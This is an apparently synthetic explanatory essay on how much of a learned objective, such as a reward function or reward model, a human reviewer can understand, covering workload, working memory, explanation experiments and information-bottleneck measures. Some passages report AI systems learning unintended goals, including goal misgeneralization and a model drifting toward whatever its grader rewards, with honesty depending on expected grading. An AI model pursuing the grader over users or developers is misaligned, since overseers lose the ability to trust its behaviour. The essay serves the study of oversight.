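# How much of a learned objective fits within a human reviewer's attention

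## What is a learned objective, and what does its reviewer see?

A learned objective is the standard a trained AI system has learned for scoring things as better or worse. Nobody writes it into the system directly, so it can differ from what the designers wrote down. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's scores or actions fit the feedback it gets, and the objective is encoded somewhere in those numbers. Before a developer deploys the system, a reviewer may have to judge whether its objective is acceptable. The reviewer cannot read the objective directly from the numbers, so they work from a shorter description, with limited time and attention.

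### Reward functions

The simplest case is a reward function: a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which the system learns to make large. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, a study of how well people understand such rules, use the common form

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here s is the situation, φ(s) is a list of features (measurable properties of the situation), and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

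For example, a robot might carry parcels across a garden. Its reward function has three weighted features: parcels delivered (+20), steps walked (−1) and flower beds crossed (−5). Delivering one parcel by the path takes 14 steps and crosses no flower bed, so the reward is 20 − 14 = 6. The short cut takes 8 steps and crosses one bed, so the reward is 20 − 8 − 5 = 7. A robot that has learned to maximise this reward will take the short cut.

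The example is small enough to hold in one's head, but a reviewer could still misread it. The weights set an exchange rate of five steps to a flower bed, so the robot tramples a bed whenever that saves more than five steps. How often this happens depends on the layout of the garden, which the formula doesn't include. A reviewer who sees only that flower beds have a negative weight might wrongly conclude that the robot avoids them. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) count this among the drawbacks of showing people the whole function, since even someone who understands every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into a plan. They add that a long list of features is hard to reason about together, and that the features inside a neural network may mean nothing to a human reader.

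### Reward models

Nobody knows how to write down the features of a good answer to an arbitrary question, let alone their weights. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning the reward function from people's feedback instead, then training the system to score well on it.

For language models, the feedback usually comes as preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Developers train a neural network, called a reward model, on many such pairs until it can score an answer it has never seen. The reward model typically starts as a copy of an existing language model.

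The training rests on a statistical formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r is the reward model's score, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected answer 1. The formula then assigns a probability of 0.73 to the choice the person made, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the right order.

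The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would produce the same loss as 2 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which describes the Bradley-Terry method as dominant in current practice, points out that the absolute score has no probabilistic meaning. A reviewer who sees that an answer scored 3.2 therefore learns almost nothing without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

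The score also comes without a reason. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer* that comparing scores reveals which answer a reward model prefers, but not which properties of the answers made the difference. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, lists many candidates: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and even the interface the labeller used. All of these end up in one number, whereas in the garden example a reviewer could separate the sum into its parts.

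### Four things a reviewer might inspect

Training of this kind involves four separate things, and it is easy to speak of one as if it were another.

- **The written intention** is the text in which a developer sets down what the system should do, including the instructions for the people who label preference pairs. It is the easiest to read, for those who can get it. According to Lambert, labelling instructions normally never leave the laboratory; OpenAI published a set in 2022 and later deleted it.
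- **The preference data** are readable one pair at a time, again for those with access. Reading all of them is another matter. One public dataset, Skywork v0.2, holds about 77,000 pairs, and at a minute each they would take a reviewer some 32 forty-hour weeks.
- **The reward model** will score any answer that a reviewer feeds it. The reviewer can collect as many scores as patience allows, but the network's internal numbers are unreadable as they stand.
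- **The goals of the system trained on the reward model** are not on file anywhere. A reviewer has to infer them, mostly from what the system does in the situations that somebody thought to test.

A finding about one stage, such as the written specification, need not hold for the next. Labellers produce the data from written instructions, but they may follow their own values instead. Lambert says the whole process, from specification through data to behaviour, is largely unaudited because companies keep their training closed.

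There is better evidence about the step from the data to the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings for both families. On the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap in values narrowed early on and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the gap took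 roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that many left a gap in reward models built on a third family, Qwen.

One-word answers are very different from what reward models usually score, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. But its existence matters to a reviewer, because someone who had read and approved every one of those pairs would still not know which of the two reward models training had produced.

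A trained system's behavior can also differ from what its reward would lead a reviewer to expect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its chatbot's habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI had intended to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality with a playful style, but the reward signal for that personality tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them, in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. Even so, as mentions of the creatures became more common under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. A careful reviewer of the reward signal could have found the preference for creature words but wrongly concluded that it would affect only the Nerdy personality.

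A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations, including one in a video game with a coin at the end of every training level. Heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish between the two goals.

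*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an even plainer example in a small grid world. The agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it. Monsters were present for nearly all of each 25-step training episode, so gathering shields was sensible. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not do this. The reward function has only two terms, so a reviewer could read it in a few seconds and find nothing wrong with it, yet still be mistaken about what the agent had learned to pursue.

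The agent with the shields is a counterexample to a hope in the original case for reward modelling. Leike and colleagues wrote that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. The same paper does, however, treat the alignment of the reward model and that of the trained system as separate matters.

The trained system may even come to aim at the grading itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.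 Across saved stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, this difference grew. On two tests of honesty, whether the late stage behaved honestly depended heavily on what it had come to believe the grader rewarded. These stages had no safety training, so the result does not directly apply to released models. But for a system like that, reviewing the reward model helps predict behaviour only while the system expects that reward model to grade it.

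Most research on shortened descriptions concerns reward models, preference datasets, or reward functions in small test worlds, so it applies only indirectly to the goals of the finished system.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

A reviewer may need to predict what the objective will favour, spot a fault in it, or say what to change, and each task requires different information from the description. In the garden example, predicting means naming the route the robot will take. Spotting the fault means noticing that the robot will flatten a flower bed to save six steps. Saying what to change means knowing that a weight of −7 on flower beds would reverse the choice (20 − 8 − 7 = 5, against 6 for the path), and that a garden with a longer detour would need a heavier penalty.

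Researchers have standard tests of whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two of them. In forward simulation, someone predicts a model's output from the input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, someone sees one case explained and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. Explanations can sound excellent and still fail these tests. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then had other language models use the explanations to predict that behaviour on altered prompts. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

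People who can predict a model's output may still miss its faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Like the robot's reward function, the model was a weighted sum of features, but it was used to predict prices and was not an objective. Some participants could see the weights while others saw only the model's output, and the model had either two features or eight. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature version were the best at guessing what the model would predict.

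The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than participants who could not. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, which fits their suspicion that the visible weights gave participants too much to take in.

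An explanation can also predict a reward model's preferences without identifying what to repair. He and colleagues trained a language model to name the behaviours that a reward model rewards, and checked each one by rewriting answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one. For one reward model, the best version of the explainer correctly predicted the preferred answer about 92% of the time, but only 48% of the behaviours it named passed both checks. Some of the failures may be due to clumsy rewriting. Still, a behaviour that merely tends to accompany high scores is enough for prediction, but it is the wrong target for repair. The explanations did help with repair in another way. He and colleagues used them to pick out likely biases, wrote new preference pairs in which the rejected answer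 showed the bias, and retrained the reward model. It then performed better on tests of superficial tricks for earning a high score.

### The short forms

Descriptions of a learned objective commonly take one of four forms. Rules restate the objective as conditions and outcomes, such as "cross a flower bed only if that saves more than five steps". Examples show particular situations or answers and the choice the objective favours in each. A list of influential features names the properties that move the score most, often with their weights. A summary in words describes what the objective favours, such as "quick deliveries, with some care for the plants".

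That last summary is true, but a reviewer could approve it without suspecting what will happen to the flowers. A fuller description would take more of the reviewer's attention, and a real reward model has far more than three features to describe. How much of a learned objective can a reviewer take in through any of these forms, and does that include the part that could do harm?

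## How much explanation can a reviewer take in?

The best-known limit on attention is the capacity of working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at one moment. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items there. In 2001 Nelson Cowan put the figure nearer four when people can't rehearse the items or group them together.

How much of an explanation a reviewer can take in depends on what counts as an item. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA. Nine separate letters are hard to remember, but a reader who knows the American agencies can group them as CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists call such a group a chunk. The number of chunks in an explanation therefore depends on the reader. Someone who has read dozens of reward functions may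 take in "−5 per flower bed" as one chunk, while a newcomer has to remember the feature, the number and the meaning of the minus sign separately.

Even a very simple reward function seems to take some attention. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people had to learn which responses led to a desired outcome. Instead of points, they saw abstract images labelled as "goal" or "nongoal". They could learn from the images, but not as well as people learn from points, probably because they had to keep in mind what counted as success while they worked out how to achieve it.

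More recently, Zheng and Meister estimated the total output of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries roughly one bit because the earlier letters make it easy to guess. The estimate measures how fast people choose between actions, not how much they understand or remember, or how much of what they read bears on their decision. A reviewer who studies a reward model for a week and then rejects it has produced about one bit with that verdict, however much they learned. Dividing the size of a reward model by this rate therefore wouldn't show how long a review would take.

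### More than a year of reading

Reading speed is a more useful guide. Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. Take 240 as a round number, and suppose a dataset has 80,000 preference pairs, slightly more than Skywork v0.2. If the prompt and two answers come to 400 words per pair, then one reading takes

80,000 × 400 = 32,000,000 words
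32,000,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 133,000 minutes ≈ 2,200 hours

Reading all 80,000 pairs would take one reviewer about 55 forty-hour weeks, assuming 400 words per pair. Halving that length would halve the time, but the estimate doesn't include time to compare the answers, check facts or take notes. In one working week, a reviewer could read 1,440 pairs, which is less than 2% of the dataset. If a serious fault appeared in only eight pairs, a random sample of 1,440 would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

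Nearly everything this reviewer reads will be fine, which makes it harder to keep them attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system rises sharply as the system makes fewer errors.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an employer can't see whether a reviewer is checking, and so pays a bonus whenever no error gets through. If one output in ten is wrong, careful checking raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be worth at least ten times the effort of a check. If one output in a thousand is wrong, the bonus must be worth at least a thousand times the effort, and the employer has to pay it for almost every output, including those the reviewer approved without checking.

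This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers stop paying attention. Some people check carefully out of professional pride, although Wharton warns managers against relying on that alone. The argument also suggests helping people tell where a system is likely to fail, so that oversight takes less effort. Someone reviewing 80,000 pairs in no particular order has no such guidance.

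### Two explanations of one agent

Nobody can read everything, so reviewers have to work from a shorter explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how much of one people can use. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants studied an agent that played a simple war game. Its tank sat in the middle of a four-quadrant map, and at each of 14 decision points it had to attack an object in one quadrant. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

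The agent had learned to predict its future score, and it chose whichever attack had the highest prediction. Such a prediction is usually a single number, but the researchers trained this agent to predict six kinds of reward separately, including damage to enemy forts and the destruction of towns. The total was then

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s, and each term on the right is the part of that total that comes from one kind of reward. The researchers showed each part as a bar. Someone comparing the bars for two possible attacks could see, for instance, that the agent had accepted some damage to a friendly fort in return for destroying an enemy one.

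They also made saliency maps, which show the parts of a situation that a prediction depends on. Their software altered one property of one object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and recorded how much the prediction changed. Objects with a large effect appeared brighter on the map.

One group saw the bars, another saw the maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the agent's moves and the score. At each decision point, participants guessed what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions mainly on four facts: the agent acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies rather than friends, and preferred large, healthy targets.

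The people who saw both explanations wrote the best descriptions and were the only group to score significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = 0.005), but they were not reliably better at guessing the next move. At three of the 14 decision points, they did worst of the four groups, and the people with no explanation did best.

At one of those points, a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the agent's preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant. Mentioning that preference earned marks in the written descriptions, and it was broadly true of the agent, but it led to the wrong answer in this case.

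Anderson and colleagues attribute these results to information overload, and some participants complained that the display was confusing. But the researchers identified the three decision points after seeing the data. At two other points, where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, people with both explanations did best, though no better than random guessing. Nobody noticeably improved over the session, and the researchers acknowledge that 14 decisions may have been too few to learn from.

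The time people took was clearer evidence of strain. At every decision point, showing people both bars and maps added more time, compared with showing no explanation, than the sum of what each added alone. Everyone had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the rest, but people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

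People with both explanations may have spent some of the extra time looking at extra saliency maps. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that these people could look at up to four rows of maps, while the maps-only group had one. This is a simpler possibility than the two explanations interfering with each other, although the result looks like interference.

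### Workload, and what it bought

In the 2020 account, participants also rated how demanding they found the task. They used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success, here on a 21-point scale. Sanneman and colleagues define workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available, so the same explanation may be a heavier load for a tired reviewer than for a fresh one.

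Among participants who received an explanation, those who saw the reward bars reported more mental demand than those who saw only the maps (p = 0.007, a difference of about half a standard deviation). But the bars also revealed a fault in what the agent had learned, which the maps didn't. The agent often predicted heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes made random moves, including attacks on friends, and its predictions still accounted for such moves after training, when it no longer made them.

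Only eight of the 124 participants described this fault. All eight had seen the reward bars, though most people who saw the bars missed the fault. Removing the bars to make the review easier would have removed the most direct evidence of the fault.

A high workload score is hard to interpret by itself. Anderson and colleagues treat the effort of solving a problem or learning from an explanation as different from the effort wasted on finding the relevant part of a display or working out what it means, but the Task Load Index does not separate them. Two reviewers could give the same rating for mental demand when one was thinking hard about a trade-off and the other was trying to read the chart.

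### Adding features

The agent in the war game had six kinds of reward throughout, so the experiment couldn't show what happens as an objective gets larger. Sanneman and Shah studied this in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared several ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features.

One method gave people direct information about the reward function. Another used abstractions, which group related features under one heading. If a garden robot had separate penalties for crushing tulips, crushing roses and breaking pots, an abstraction might combine them as "damage to the garden".

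As the number of features grew, workload rose and understanding fell. Direct information was effective for both simple and complex reward functions, but showing people all or nearly all of the function was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. In the more complex settings, they were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

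There is thus a fairly strong case for showing a reviewer the actual reward function when the function is short enough and the reviewer has time to study it. An abstraction can make a longer function easier to review, but it hides differences within each group. For example, a reviewer who sees only "damage to the garden" can't tell that the robot's penalty for a broken pot is ten times its penalty for a crushed tulip.

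Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), draws on a series of such experiments, which varied the number of features, the number of robots and the number of tasks people had to perform at once. The results suggest a trade-off between complete information and workload, and show that a helpful abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user.

More surprisingly, participants gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots. Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones. If so, a longer list can be easier to take in than a shorter one, provided that a reviewer can understand each entry on its own.

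The robots in these experiments had reward functions with features that people could name. A reward model for a language model doesn't come with a list of named features, so someone has to produce one before a reviewer can count them.

### Unfamiliar concepts

Features also differ in how hard they are to take in. To study this, Narayanan and colleagues wrote sets of if-then rules by hand. The rules described the tastes of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, the rules for what it liked and a recommended meal, and had to decide whether the meal fitted the rules. In a parallel version, the aliens were ill and the recommendations were medicines.

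The researchers varied the length of the rule sets (2, 6 or 10 lines) and the number of things a rule's outcome could mention (2 or 5). They also varied how often the same conditions were repeated. Some sets introduced one to five new concepts. For example, a line might define "windy" to mean that the alien was checking the news or coughing, and a later line would list what the alien ate when it was "windy". The alternative was to write out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied. The researchers expected that defining the term would save time.

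Almost every kind of added complexity slowed participants down, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. Participants also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each defined a concept for the next.

This makes chunks look less helpful than they did with the letters CIAFBINSA. "CIA" saves effort because the reader already knows it, but "windy" has a new sense that the reader must learn and remember to apply. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that a reward model favours "type-3 hedging" could have to keep returning to the definition, even though the phrase is short. The effort of learning new terms may also be partly why Sanneman's abstractions had to suit the user.

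Practice might reduce this difficulty. Every question concerned a different alien with its own rules, so participants had no chance to get used to a concept. Someone who reviews reward models every week with the same vocabulary would probably find it easier.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to two more tasks. Besides checking a recommendation, people had to produce one from the rules and say whether changing one of the alien's circumstances would affect the answer. The new tasks are close to forward and counterfactual simulation. The researchers recorded speed, accuracy and how easy people found the rules to use. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did, in all three tasks and both versions.

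Participants in both experiments could assume that the rules correctly described what the alien wanted. A reviewer deciding whether an objective is acceptable must apply the rules and also judge whether they are good. The response times in these experiments therefore likely understate how long a real review would take.

An explanation can be too short. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the truthfulness and completeness of explanations for a recommendation system, and found that completeness was important for helping people form an accurate picture of the system. Anderson and colleagues add that the system recommended music, and that participants understood which features it relied on better than how it used them. A reviewer with a similar gap in understanding could name every feature a reward model uses and still have little idea how it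 would weigh politeness against accuracy.

Kulesza and colleagues later drew up four principles for explaining AI systems to non-experts. Two of them are "be complete" and "do not overwhelm the user", and no explanation of a large enough objective can follow both.

### When an explanation doesn't add to the load

More explanation does not always mean more work for the reviewer. Sanneman and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which making AI systems more transparent reduced workload, four in which it increased workload and four in which it made little difference. The studies involved different tasks and systems, so these counts don't show which result is typical.

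When workload fell, it was because people had better access to critical information. An explanation can reduce the reader's work even if it makes the description longer. In the garden example, a reviewer who sees only the weights must calculate how many steps a flower bed is worth to the robot, and one more sentence could give the answer.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found little change in mental demand. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone and then with an AI system, in four stages of ten images each. In the first stage, the system gave only a diagnosis. The second added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the third marked the suspected location of the tumour, and the fourth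 showed the system's confidence in each marked area.

After each stage, the clinicians rated their mental demand and stress on a five-point scale, using two questions from the Task Load Index. Average mental demand was 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11 points lower at the three later stages than at the stage that gave only a diagnosis, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Compared with the same diagnosis-only stage, stress was 0.39 points higher when the system marked the tumour's location (p = 0.015). It was 0.21 points higher at each of the other two stages, but those increases could have been due to chance.

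Rezaeian and colleagues write in their discussion that the most detailed explanation increased mental demand, but in their own analysis demand was slightly lower with that explanation than with the diagnosis alone. The experiment still can't rule out an increase. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have made the later ones easier and offset a real increase in effort. An experiment with 28 people can also easily miss a modest effect.

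More explanation can improve people's decisions. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) tested this in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* with a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Participants started with the data, a prediction and one explanation, then received further explanations that complemented the first. Their performance and confidence both increased.

This looks like the opposite of what happened at the worst decision points in the war game. At least two differences could explain this. Baniecki and colleagues presented the explanations in sequence, while the people in the war game saw bars and maps together. Baniecki and colleagues also recruited machine learning experts, while Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose people who knew little about AI. Because the experiments differ in both ways, we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

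Some separate evidence suggests that expertise matters. *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Franklin, 2022) reviews research in which people with a background in AI got more use out of numerical explanations than less technical people did. It also describes an experiment in which people found a plain-English list of a model's variables more understandable and trustworthy than a numerical breakdown of their influence. A developer who tests a review document on its own engineers may therefore misjudge how well an outside reviewer will cope with it.

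### Would an overloaded reviewer notice?

Misunderstanding the objective while feeling sure of the conclusion is more dangerous than running out of time, because a reviewer who runs out of time knows the review is unfinished. The experiments provide much less evidence about this misplaced confidence. Anderson and colleagues left out a question about confidence because the sessions were too short, so we cannot tell whether the people who made the worst predictions with both explanations realised they were struggling.

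Research on trust offers conflicting hints. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise clinicians, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust and led people to rely on the systems too much. Short or missing explanations avoided this over-reliance but reduced trust. Franklin, however, reports that in work with Ferguson and Lagnado, people generally judged more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy. Readers might therefore differ in whether a long explanation makes them more trusting, and their reaction doesn't show whether they have understood it.

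The ultrasound experiment showed a slight sign of misplaced confidence. When the AI system reported a probability of at least 90% for its diagnosis, the clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than when it reported no probability. Rezaeian and colleagues think the clinicians were relying too heavily on the system, which was right only about 80% of the time. But the cases with no probability all came from the first stage with AI help, so the order of the stages could have affected this result too.

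The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closer to a reviewer's situation, because the model made a mistake that people could catch. The success of the note about unusual apartments suggests that participants who saw the model's weights had overlooked the mistake, rather than considered the price and felt sure it was right. A reviewer who overlooks a fault and one who confidently dismisses it will both approve the objective. A warning about where to look may be enough to help the first, but the second needs a reason to doubt their conclusion.

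None of these experiments supports a fixed maximum number of items for an explanation. Miller's seven and Cowan's four concern what people can hold in their heads, but a reviewer can look back at the document, although this takes time. Narayanan and colleagues found that longer rule sets took longer to use but did not identify a length beyond which people could no longer use them. Ten familiar, independent rules may well be easier to take in than four that depend on one another and on newly invented terms.

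A developer who limits every description to seven points is relying on a number from research about memory. The developer would learn more by writing descriptions of several lengths for an objective with a known fault, then measuring how many reviewers find the fault at each length and how long they take.

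## How can we measure what a shorter description loses?

To compare short descriptions, we need to measure how much of the original each one keeps and how much relying on it would mislead a reader. Word count is a poor measure of how much a description keeps, because a long description can repeat itself. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, provides a better measure.

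### Bits kept and errors made

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to find a short code for one thing that preserves as much information as possible about another. Speech is one of their examples. A recording of a voice includes accent and background noise, but someone who only wants to know the words needs little of that.

Sanneman and colleagues apply the method to reward functions, using three quantities:

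- X is the features of a situation.
- Z is the group in which the description places that situation.
- Y is the reward.

The reader sees only the group and has to work out the reward from it, as with a map of the garden that shows one value for each region. The method looks for the grouping that makes the following as large as possible:

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(Y;Z) is how much the group reveals about the reward. I(X;Z) is how much it reveals about the features, which Sanneman and colleagues call the complexity of the description. The number β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity.

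Complexity is zero when every situation falls into the same group, and it rises as the groups get finer. Sanneman and colleagues compare this to colour words, because a language with a word for crimson conveys more about a precise colour than one with only "red". If the groups are equally likely and each situation belongs to exactly one, the complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

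Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the group alone. The best prediction for a group is the average reward of the situations in it.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of eight equally likely squares, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 points. A description with only one group can give only the overall average, 4.5. It costs 0 bits, and its distortion is

(3.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 2.5² + 3.5²) ÷ 8 = 5.25

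Telling the reader whether the square is in 1–4 or 5–8 takes 1 bit. The reader can then predict 2.5 or 6.5, and the distortion falls to 1.25. Using four groups of two neighbours takes 2 bits and leaves a distortion of 0.25, while identifying the exact square takes 3 bits and leaves none. The first bit therefore reduces the distortion by 4, the second by 1 and the third by only 0.25.

A badly chosen bit reduces distortion much less. Grouping the odd values (1, 3, 5, 7) against the even ones (2, 4, 6, 8) also takes 1 bit, but the group averages are 4 and 5, and the distortion is still 5. The loss therefore depends on which values the description groups together as well as on how many bits it keeps.

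The bottleneck formula gives both groupings the same value, 1 − β. Learning that the reward is odd rules out four of the eight possible values, and so does learning that it is low, so I(Y;Z) is 1 bit in both cases. Mutual information depends on which rewards the reader can rule out, not on how far apart the remaining ones are.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found related problems whenever X determines Y, as the features do in a reward function. With the eight squares, every bit about the square is also a bit about the reward, so the formula comes to (1 − β) times the number of bits. The eight-group description therefore scores highest when β is below 1, and the one-group description when β is above 1. No value of β singles out two groups or four, so a developer can't get a medium-length description by adjusting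 β.

They also showed that a rather useless description can count as optimal at any level of complexity. It randomly gives either the exact reward or a blank. For the eight squares, giving the exact reward a third of the time conveys 1 bit, as much as splitting them into low and high. But its distortion is 3.5, compared with 1.25 for the split, so measuring distortion separately reveals the problem.

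Distortion is an average, however, so a mistake about a rare situation barely changes it, no matter how dangerous the situation is.

### Do bits and errors match what people experience?

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people understand a reward function less well as distortion rises, and whether their workload rises with complexity. They ran one experiment with grids and another with colours.

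Each grid had 25 squares, with rewards between −1 and +1. In the "Manhattan" grid, the best square was worth +1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to −1. In the other grid, every square had a random reward. The colour experiment used 122 colours. In one version, the reward was the amount of blue in the colour. In the other, the researchers cut the blue scale into eight bands and gave them jumbled rewards, so two almost identical blues could be worth 0.5 and −0.5.

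Software that solves the bottleneck problem sorted the squares or colours into one to eight regions, which participants saw as a heat map with one value per region. To get maps with the same complexity but more distortion, the researchers had the software make some groupings for the wrong purpose. In the grids, these grouped squares by column or row. For the colours, some grouped by the amount of red, which barely helps predict the amount of blue. Like the odd and even groups, these maps use bits on the wrong distinctions. Three ways of grouping at five levels of complexity gave each reward function 15 possible maps.

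Sanneman and colleagues excluded six of the 51 participants in the grid experiment and two of the 47 in the colour experiment for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. That left 45 in each, or about three people per map for each reward function. Every participant saw one map of a smooth reward function and one of a random or jumbled one, and took two tests on each.

In the feature-ranking test, participants ranked regions of the grid, or colours, by how much they were worth. The score is the number of pairwise judgements that the participant's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, both rankings include "A above B" and "A above C", but the true one has "B above C" where the participant's has "C above B". Two of the four judgements are shared, so the score is 0.5.

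In the best-demonstration test, participants chose the route that they thought would earn the most reward. The score is

1 − (R(best) − R(chosen)) ÷ (R(best) − R(worst))

where R is the true reward for a route. If the best route earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the participant's route earns 5, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Participants also answered the six workload questions from the NASA Task Load Index.

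The table gives the rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. Those without a note were significant at p < 0.001.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
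| Colours, jumbled | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

The evidence is strongest for feature ranking, which got worse for all four reward functions as distortion rose. The link between complexity and workload was significant only for the random grid, but it became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined each participant's two answers and allowed for some people reporting higher workload throughout (p < 0.001 for the grids and p < 0.05 for the colours). The same analysis found no significant link between distortion and best demonstration for the colours (p = 0.12).

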